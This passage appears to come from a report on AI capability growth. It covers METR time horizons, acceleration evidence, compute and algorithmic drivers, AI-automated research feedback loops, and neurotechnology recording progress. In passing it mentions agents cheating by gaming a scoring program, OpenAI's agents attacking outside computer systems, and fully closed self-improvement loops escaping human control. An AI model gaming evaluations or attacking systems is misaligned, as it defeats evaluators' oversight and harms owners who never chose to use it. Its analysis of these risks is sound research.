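How much a delay in oversight matters depends on how fast AI capability doubles, and METR's time horizons are the best-known evidence on that. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) because benchmark scores had become hard to interpret. If a model's score on a set of science questions rises from 60% to 70%, an employer still doesn't know what the model can now do at work, and scores can't exceed 100%. Time horizons are based on human working time, which has no upper limit, and everyone knows roughly what an hour's work is.

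### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score. The first collection had 170 tasks. The easiest, such as a question about programming language syntax, take a person a few seconds, and the hardest take about 30 hours.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR then hires skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, and times them working as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. If three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the task's length is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, which is two hours. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates.

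Then the AI agent attempts every task six times. Staff check suspicious runs for cheating, such as an agent that games the scoring program without doing the work. This gives a success rate for each task, and METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% on short tasks to near 0% on long ones. One way of writing it is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

where $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes people time $t$, and $k$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$ the chance is exactly one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. Setting $p$ to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, $h \cdot 4^{-1/k}$.

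If a model has a 50% horizon of eight hours and $k = 1$, the curve gives an 80% horizon of two hours and a 99% horizon of about five minutes. If $k = 0.5$, the 80% horizon is only half an hour. METR publishes the 50% and 80% horizons but not the 99% horizon, which a company would want to know when deciding whether an agent may delete files. Estimating the 99% horizon would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the estimate.

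A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, but people often misread it as how long the agent works alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the chance of success varies from one two-hour task to another. On tasks near its horizon, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

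### From seven months to under four

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's estimates for a series of leading models:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

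METR's first estimate, the seven-month doubling time, dates from March 2025 and covers models released since 2019. In January 2026 METR expanded the collection to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. These were soon too few, because Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, solved some of the hardest tasks. METR could not determine the limit of its ability, and the 95% confidence interval for its time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that one task more or less might have moved the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. The estimates had also become more sensitive to the method of analysis. When METR corrected a modelling mistake in March, its estimates of recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%.

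This noise made forecasting difficult. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, guessed in January that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. By March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the Opus 4.6 result made that guess look much too low.

The newer figure of 3.6 months comes from November 2026, when METR published results on a new set of longer tasks. Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models' horizon at up to 27 hours, which is close to Cotra's original guess. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. If it had kept doubling every seven months, it would have reached only about seven hours by then.

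METR also tested models on tasks that depend on judgment, and they did worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tasks. Models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who judged none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" on designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Judgment is improving too, but METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

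### Whether progress has sped up

Progress accelerates, in the sense used here, only if the doubling time gets shorter. A horizon that keeps doubling every seven months grows exponentially without accelerating, and makes a straight line on a logarithmic chart.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration in April on four measures: Epoch's own index, which combines many benchmarks; the logarithm of METR's time horizon; an index of mathematics benchmarks; and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date, to the earlier results on each measure. They checked how well each curve predicted later results, mainly those in the following six months. This is a harder test than fitting past results, because a flexible curve can fit those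 well and still be useless for forecasting.

On three of the measures, the best forecasts came from two straight lines, one for older models and one for "reasoning" models, which produce a chain of thought before they answer. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and companies have done little training for those conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration.

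The three measures that agree are not independent, since all rely heavily on programming and mathematics. A pair of straight lines means that progress sped up once, rather than continuously. Epoch could not rule out curves that show continuous acceleration, several of which predicted almost as well.

Amodei's "drastic acceleration" began after Epoch's data ended. The main outside evidence for it is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capability was advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so other researchers cannot check how METR reached that figure.

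### Objections to the time horizon

Nathan Witkin, the measure's most thorough critic, concludes in *Against the METR graph* that it shows almost nothing. He first objects that the tasks are tidier than real work. A program can mark them, they involve no other people or agents, a single mistake rarely ruins the result, and little changes unless the agent changes it. METR listed these differences itself and rated its tasks for "messiness". In the original study, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half.

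METR accepts much of this. Its staff compare a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, since an experienced employee already knows the project. They also found that agents score substantially lower when people judge the whole piece of work than when an automatic test does. In January 2026, METR pointed out that none of its tasks involves a continuing exchange with a human, so even an AI with a three-year horizon might not be able to do a three-year job alone.

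Critics also object that the tasks are mostly software. METR responded with a follow-up study that found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the time horizons themselves differed greatly. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

Witkin's most serious criticism is that the people METR timed may have been slower than suitable experts. In the largest group of tasks, METR relied on 286 successful attempts at 97 tasks, about three each. It recruited people mainly through its employees' professional contacts and paid them by the hour, which gave them a reason to work slowly. It also offered bonuses for speed, but Witkin thinks these were too uncertain to outweigh that incentive. In a separate comparison, METR's engineers fixed problems in their own code 5 to 18 times faster than the contractors did, so a "five-hour" task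 might take a suitable expert one hour. Some tasks or their solutions were also public and may have been in the models' training data.

METR defends its estimates by arguing that the trend holds even if the horizon lengths are far off. If every recorded time were ten times too long, the true horizon would be a tenth of the published one. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, it would reach the published figure in a year. A constant error also cancels out of the factor $2^{L/d}$, which measures how far the current model exceeds the last one that overseers checked.

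Witkin replies that the error may vary with task length, because contractors may be only a little slower than experts on short tasks but far slower on long ones. If a tenfold increase in contractor time corresponded to only a fivefold increase in expert time, a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months in contractor time would double about every 5 months in expert time. Growth would then be slower than METR reports but still faster than METR first estimated.

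*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a later reanalysis by the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and for failed human attempts. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, though the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analysis could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people. If METR did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short and growth has been faster than METR reports, which is the opposite of Witkin's concern.

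Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, asked whether the time a task takes people is a good guide to how hard it is for AI. Across 228 tasks and 26 models, tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute time horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This supports the broader claim in Lewis (2026), *General capability*, that no scale of AI capability has equal steps, so there is no single answer to how fast capability is growing. But the best models crossed the 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 in 2023 and o1 in 2024. This range can't explain the growth since then, which came on longer tasks, where human time tracks AI difficulty much better.

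### Performance on real work

Workplace results are harder to reconcile with the trend. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) measured how the company's agents did on work that its own researchers gave them. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. They handled 79% of the checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models.

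Reliability was lower still. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses Epoch's index to reconstruct a September horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which puts the real horizons at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google. OpenAI's numbers roughly fit the flatter of the two curves above, with $k$ near 0.5. Its agents can do some long tasks but also fail a fair number of short ones.

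The ratio is so large partly because of the reconstruction, since METR never measured an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the tasks employees assigned may have been impossible. More importantly, he found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the projections implied. METR's defence of the trend depends on AI improving at similar rates on real work and test tasks, which didn't happen here. However, this evidence covers only four months at one company.

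Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models, including the two leading models on Epoch's index, on tasks that Epoch's staff do. None met the standard Epoch sets for employees.

The best measure of capability depends on the use. A hospital needs an agent that is right nearly every time, so the workplace figures are the better guide. A criminal who can run an agent a hundred times and ignore the failures needs only an occasional success, so for attacks the test results may be more accurate. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, a hundred attempts would produce at least one success more than 99% of the time. Attempts are not fully independent, since a model fails some tasks every time, but repeated attempts still make an unreliable capability usable.

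### The normal-technology view

A capability can exist for years before it changes much. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this point central to *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to spread through society as electricity and the internet did, with people remaining in charge of it, not because they think its effects will be minor.

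The argument separates invention, application and adoption. Researchers invent a better model, companies build products on it, and then people and organisations change how they work to use them. Different things limit the speed of each step. Makers of self-driving cars needed years of experience on real roads to deal with rare failures that laboratory tests had missed. Factory owners got little from electric motors until they had rearranged their buildings and retrained their workers, which took decades. On this view, most of AI's benefits and harms arrive with adoption, so slow adoption gives regulators and users time to find faults. The lag that matters would then start when an organisation begins using a capability, possibly long after it appeared in a laboratory.

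Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their main argument while accepting more of the case for rapid change. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative but expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit its pace. They want society to put more effort into resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm.

Commenting on Anthropic's figures for how many of its tasks AI now does, Narayanan notes that AI writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet they still need engineers, and it is unclear whether the software has become better for its users. He expects the same in research, where people will hand over whatever they can specify as a task and keep the work in between, which is essential but hard to specify. He thinks this human bottleneck is good because it leaves enough points at which people can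 check and redirect the work.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defends the framework "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. In the comment on Anthropic, he describes a fully closed loop, with no people involved, as the point where human control could fail and as a better target for regulation than training compute. Amodei has a similar worry. It is still disputed how near such a loop is and how much danger there is without one.

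### Where adoption is fast or unnecessary

Critics of this view often cite the number of users. Bengio and colleagues counted at least 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems, and found that AI had spread faster than the personal computer. But a person who asks a chatbot for a recipe and a company that lets an agent run its payroll both count as users. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, finds everyday use ordinary, even boring.

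Evidence of deep adoption is better for programmers. METR ran controlled trials in which experienced developers did some tasks with AI and some without, and models from early 2025 slowed them down. By early 2026, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), newer models were speeding developers up, and the trial had become unreliable because some developers would not take part or held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Programmers' habits changed quickly, but AI is strongest in software, and a programmer can start using it without asking many other people to change.

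AI companies also invent, build and adopt AI themselves, so they skip most of the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company's researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, and that their use is growing faster than that of other teams. People there still set research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. But a company can use a new model internally before releasing it to the public, and slow adoption by hospitals and banks would not protect anyone if that internal use caused an accident.

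AI can harm people who have not adopted it. When OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems in 2026, the owners of those systems had not chosen to use the agents. Criminals can also use AI against people who don't use it themselves. Slow adoption can make matters worse, because an attacker can switch to a new model in a day while a hospital may take years to replace old software. The normal-technology view is therefore more convincing about jobs and productivity than about attacks and laboratory accidents. Kapoor and his co-authors partly address this problem by emphasizing resilience, since better-defended computers are safer whoever attacks them.

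Another reply, by the blogger theahura (2026), challenges the idea of a human bottleneck. *AI is not a normal technology* argues that the whole dispute depends on whether AI will eventually do everything people can do, including managing other AIs. Companies could pay people to record themselves doing whatever work remains and train the next model on the recordings. If that succeeded, no intermediate work would be left for people. METR's results on judgment, which are relevant to this question, show weak but improving performance.

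### Facts that would settle the dispute

OpenAI could give each new model the same set of real research tasks and publish the success rates. If the horizon on those tasks doubled about every four months through 2027, it would be hard to argue that test results badly overstate progress. If it barely grew while test scores rose sharply, much of the measured growth would be irrelevant to work, though it might still be relevant to attackers.

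Narayanan expects no sudden jump in the pace of progress as the share of research tasks done by AI approaches 100%. Testing this prediction would require data on that share, the number of decisions people still make, and the rate at which new models improve, all from the same company over the same months. The companies currently hold most of this data.

For the rest of the economy, agents' permissions would be more informative than user counts. An insurer or a regulator could ask firms how many agents can spend money or change live systems without a person's approval, and how quickly that number is growing. For each serious incident, investigators could record whether the people harmed had chosen to use the system. Slow adoption would allow more time if most of them had, but if many had not, the time available would depend mainly on how soon someone with a new model could misuse it or lose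 control of it.

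## What drives the growth: chips, algorithms and AI research done by AI

The first premise of the argument for governing the pace was that capability is growing fast and that its growth may accelerate. Whether growth can accelerate depends on what drives it. Capability rises with training compute, $T$, and with algorithmic efficiency, $A$, which increases as developers need less compute to reach a given level of capability. If $A$ doubles, a developer can reach the same capability with half as many chips. The product $A \times T$ is called effective compute.

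If $T$ grows 2.5-fold a year and $A$ threefold, effective compute grows 7.5-fold every year. This growth accelerates only if the growth rate of $T$ or $A$ rises.

### Chips and hardware overhang

Chip supply is still growing exponentially, but the rate has fallen. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power was growing about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. In October 2026 Epoch estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. That is 2.5-fold growth a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

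Capacity to run agents has grown faster. Epoch estimated that it grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because of newer chips, and expected growth to slow. A company can also give its agents a larger share of the chips it already has. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. The share cannot keep growing at that rate for long, because it cannot exceed 100%. If it had reached 20%, for example, it could grow at most fivefold from there.

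Electricity limits hardware growth, since a data centre can wait years for a grid connection. Advanced packaging, the manufacturing step that joins a processor to its memory, is another limit. Developers have also cancelled data-centre projects after local opposition. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 such cancellations in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

Capabilities can grow quickly even when chip growth is slow if there is a hardware overhang, meaning that companies own more computing power than their current methods can use well. A better method can then spread as fast as people can copy software. If a company's chips can run 100,000 copies of an agent and a researcher finds a way to run each copy on a tenth of the compute, the company can run a million copies the same day. Halting training while chip factories kept working would make the overhang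 larger.

### Algorithms

Researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency indirectly. They measure how much capability has risen, work out how much of the rise the extra compute explains, and attribute the rest to algorithms.

The estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect differ widely. Ho and colleagues found in 2024 that the compute needed for a given result in pre-training fell to a third each year. For training as a whole, Whitfill and colleagues in 2025 estimated a 3.5-fold yearly gain, and Anson Ho of Epoch AI in 2026 estimated a tenfold one. If a model cost $100 million to train, developers could match it two years later for about $11 million at a threefold yearly gain, or for $1 million at a tenfold gain.

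Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). He reported that most Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, a threshold in some AI laws. He also wrote that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. If so, outsiders have probably underestimated the contribution of algorithms, since they credit algorithms only with the growth that compute doesn't explain.

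Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is consistent with the first claim, because finding better algorithms takes a great deal of compute. Epoch estimated that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development (R&D) compute in 2024 went into its models' final training runs, and that most of the rest went into experiments. Pachocki's description of algorithms as discoveries made along the path of scaling also fits this claim.

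### OpenAI's pre-training record

In November 2026 Pachocki published the pre-training loss of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5. All were tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of their training. Each figure is the average loss $L = -\ln p$ over many tokens (words or pieces of words).

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss over time. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. This means the probability that a new model typically gave to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year before the change and by about 17% a year after it. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to compute and data, would have suggested a slowdown, because each further reduction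 in loss takes more compute than the last.

An online commentator suggests a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026). In this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then solved the problem, applied two years' worth of ordinary human research at once, and drew on a compute overhang. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, which is compatible with gw's account. The sevenfold ratio is therefore large partly because progress in the earlier period was slow.

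The measurement is also open to doubt. OpenAI admits that the test sample is small. It also changed its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. That change could distort comparisons with the oldest models, but it came too early to cause a break in 2026.

Loss also doesn't measure what a model learns after pre-training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A sevenfold change in the loss trend therefore does not imply a sevenfold change in the capability trend. METR researchers have since hypothesized that the loss broke its trend while the capability indexes did not because models differ in how well they use additional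 output tokens (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

OpenAI's record doesn't show how much AI itself contributed. METR's assessment of Anthropic, which found capability advancing about twice as fast as before, addressed that question directly. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team was at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and put in the work of about two and a half full-time employees. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also showed them its own speed-up analyses and its forecasts for a future model. They did not try the unreleased models.

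*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's capability index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give factors from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. METR suggests that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

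METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found that AI on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

Anthropic redacted key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. It had the right to remove anything not already public, though METR could disclose that material had been removed and whether its own findings depended on it. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers, which is plausible because a description of what made research faster would help a competitor. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capability and safety research before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

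Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI speeds up the company's research by a factor of two. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's private estimate was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed its early-warning threshold.

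The public data allow other explanations. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) notes that the pace of OpenAI's models similarly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents with that speedup, because they were still too weak. Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 might be the same step, taken a year later. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) replots METR's graph and finds that a single jump with the Mythos family of models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate, also fits well.

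Future scores could separate these explanations. If a company adopts a better training method once, its scores should settle into a faster but steady rise, whereas if its AI keeps speeding up its research, the rise should keep accelerating. A year of data from one company is too little to distinguish the two patterns.

### The feedback loop

If AI improves the algorithms that produce better AI, progress feeds on itself, but that does not guarantee acceleration. Economists have a simple model for this, which Cunningham and colleagues adapt from Charles Jones's 1995 work on economic growth. Let $R$ be research effort, $\dot{A}$ the rate at which $A$ rises, and $c$ a constant. Then

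$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = c\,R^{a}A^{-b}$$

The exponent $a$ measures how much extra effort helps. If $a = 1$, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. If $a = 0.5$, doubling the effort raises the growth rate by only about 41%, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent $b$ measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out.

Now suppose that AI does the research and that $R$ rises in exact proportion to $A$. Measuring both from a starting value of 1, we can replace $R$ with $A$:

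$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = c\,A^{a-b}$$

If $a$ is greater than $b$, the growth rate rises as $A$ rises. If $a$ is smaller, the growth rate falls, and if they are equal it stays constant. Each doubling of $A$ takes $2^{-(a-b)}$ times as long as the one before. With a first doubling of 12 months, the two sides of the line look like this:

| Doubling of $A$ | $a = 1$, $b = 0.5$ | $a = 0.5$, $b = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
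| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 17 months |
| Third | 6 months | 24 months |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 34 months |
| Fifth | 3 months | 48 months |
| All five | 34 months | 135 months |

In the accelerating case, the formula reaches infinity after 41 months. No real quantity can become infinite, so something outside the formula must eventually stop the acceleration. In the other case, AI still does all the research and software still improves without end, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

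We can estimate $a/b$ from past growth rates. When algorithms improve at a steady rate, extra effort must exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so $a/b$ equals the growth rate of $A$ divided by the growth rate of $R$. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have roughly tripled each year, which gives a ratio of 1, exactly at the threshold.

The outcome then depends on whether research effort grows as fast as $A$. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a tenfold rise in $A$ adds about 15 points to Epoch's capability index. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, the index rose 16 points, while Anthropic's engineers went from no clear benefit to a self-reported fourfold gain in productivity. That is a productivity gain of about 9% per point, so a tenfold rise in $A$ would multiply research effort by about 3.7. For acceleration to sustain itself, research effort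 would also have to rise tenfold, or about 15% per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was not yet strong enough, though it appeared to be strengthening.

That conclusion depends heavily on the estimates used. If algorithmic efficiency has grown tenfold a year, as Ho estimates, and research effort threefold, then $a/b$ is about 2.1. Research effort would need to rise only threefold for each tenfold rise in $A$, so a 3.7-fold rise would be enough. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold productivity gain is very likely an overestimate. With a twofold gain, research effort would rise only about 1.9-fold, which is too little on either estimate of algorithmic progress.

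A weak loop can still produce a temporary acceleration. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models self-improvement like the spread of a disease, with a reproduction number for improvements. If the number is above 1, each gain leads to a larger gain in the next development cycle, while below 1 the effect dies away. More chips or researchers can speed up progress without changing this number, and a loop that has just passed 1 may look like ordinary growth for some time. METR's twofold acceleration is therefore compatible with a number above or below 1.

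The length of a development cycle also limits how fast the loop can run. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, an extra gain can grow at most 1.5-fold every six months, however many agents a company runs. Companies also learn from each other. If two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.8 on their own and each passes on 0.3 to the other, neither loop would sustain itself alone, but together they reach 1.1, which an assessment of only one company could miss.

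AI may also help with only some parts of the work. If two steps each use half the compute in training, and agents cut the first step's compute to almost nothing, training becomes at most twice as efficient until somebody improves the second. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to make growth come in spurts, and they think AI progress may accelerate on easily checked tasks, such as optimising code, well before it does on others.

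### Experiments need compute

The main objection to a runaway loop is that AI systems doing research have to test their ideas, usually by training a model, so a thousand more of them may end up waiting for the same chips.

Whether they do depends on how easily labour can substitute for compute. Let $L$ be research labour, human and AI together, and $E$ the compute available for experiments. A standard formula combines them, here with equal weights:

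$$R = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}E^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

The elasticity of substitution is $1/(1-\rho)$, and a higher value means that one input can more easily replace the other. (At exactly 1 the formula becomes $R = \sqrt{LE}$.) With $E$ fixed, extra labour multiplies research effort as follows:

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
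| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 266 times |

If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 0.5, no amount of AI labour can more than double research effort. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from AI companies' past choices. Labour and compute were good substitutes in their first model but poor ones in their second, which accounted for the need to scale up experiments as the largest models grow. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

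One reply to the objection is that AI can make better use of the same chips. Chan and colleagues note that in some tests, AI systems have predicted more accurately than human experts which of two research ideas would score higher. A company that drops bad ideas early needs fewer experiments. More efficient algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, and the supply of chips keeps growing.

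But small experiments may not find the improvements that matter. Gundlach and colleagues, whose work Cunningham and colleagues discuss, estimate that pre-training algorithms improved 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest ones. If the best new methods work only at large scale, researchers have to test them at that scale, and methods invented by AI can't be used until enough chips are available. Cunningham and colleagues suggest, however, that researchers may have found methods suited to large models because they were building large models, and might look for different ones if compute stopped growing.

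METR's assessment is also relevant to the objection. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the METR researcher works backwards from the twofold acceleration to estimate how much more labour it would require. In the earlier example, $T$ grows 2.5-fold a year and $A$ threefold. Doubling the growth rate of effective compute without extra chips would require $A$ to grow about 22-fold a year, which is 2.8 times its old growth rate. If labour and compute matter equally and the elasticity is 1, labour must rise by the square of the speed-up in algorithms. Allowing for uncertainty about the acceleration and AI's part in it, Cotra estimates 4 to 9 times as much labour, and perhaps 10 times by now, because ideas have become harder to find.

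With an elasticity of 0.5, however, more labour alone could at most double research effort, so it could not produce a 2.8-fold speed-up. If METR's central estimate is right and AI is the main cause, labour and compute must be better substitutes than that, unless Anthropic also greatly increased its compute for experiments. METR's lower figure of 1.3 would not rule out an elasticity of 0.5, because it requires only a 1.6-fold speed-up in algorithms.

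Direct measurements of labour are also inconclusive. Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold gain from internal models. The company says its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. METR's Kwa (2026) argues that this increase implies researchers' output has more than doubled, if code quality has not changed, but others at METR disagree.

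Cunningham and colleagues propose an experiment in which a company gives its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. They admit that this would be expensive. A cheaper version would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make if the company doubled only their researchers, only their compute, or both.

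## Neurotechnology: progress in devices and evidence of their safety

A company that develops brain implants needs a volunteer, a surgeon and a regulator's permission before it can find out whether a new design works in a person, and then it has to see how the body reacts. AI researchers have to wait for chips instead. The argument for governing the pace of development begins with the premises that capability grows fast and that testing grows more slowly. Because the two fields face different constraints, both premises need separate evidence for neurotechnology.

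### Neurons and electrodes

The longest-running measure of progress is the number of neurons that researchers can record at the same time. In 2011 Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording collected 56 studies going back to the 1950s and found that this number had doubled about every 7.4 years. They forecast that physiologists would be recording about 1,000 neurons at once within some 15 years. The forecast was right, and laboratories now routinely record from hundreds or thousands (Musacchio, 2026, *Revisiting the Moore's law of Neuroscience, 15 years later*).

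Later estimates of the doubling time are mostly shorter, but they depend on the statistical method. Stevenson lowered his own estimate to six years. xcorr's *accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021) used a model that gives more weight to the largest recordings and got 4.5 years. A curve that let the pace change gave 3.6 years. Stevenson then tried slightly different models and got between 4.5 and 5.6 years. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) added newer papers, used only recordings made after 1990, and got 5.2 years. The Stevenson Lab website, *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording*, still gives about seven years.

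Imaging has improved much faster, with a doubling time of 1.6 years according to *NeuroAI for AI Safety*. In this method, a microscope films neurons that light up when active. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) says it can record about one million neurons in mice. But researchers usually have to alter the neurons genetically and need a clear view of the brain, so implant makers cannot simply adopt the method.

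Most of these records come from animals. *Grand challenges for systems neuroscience* describes recordings of tens of thousands of neurons in rodents, and says researchers have only begun to use such methods in monkeys and people. Implants have nevertheless improved at a similar rate to laboratory electrodes. The NeuroPort array, first implanted in a paralysed person in 2004, has 96 electrodes, according to *Brain-computer interface*, a review for clinicians. The implant that Elon Musk's company Neuralink first put into a person in 2024 has 1,024, nearly 11 times as many, which is equivalent to a doubling every 5.9 years. The number of electrodes is only a rough guide to the number of neurons recorded, because one electrode may pick up several cells or none, and neighbouring electrodes may pick up the same cell.

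AI's time horizon doubles every 3.6 months by METR's latest estimate, about 17 times as fast as the 5.2-year figure for neurons.

### Speech decoders

The most impressive results from implants have been in restoring speech. As a person tries to speak, a decoder estimates speech sounds from the brain's commands to the lips, tongue and larynx, and a language model selects the most likely words. Researchers report the speed and the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words the person meant to say.

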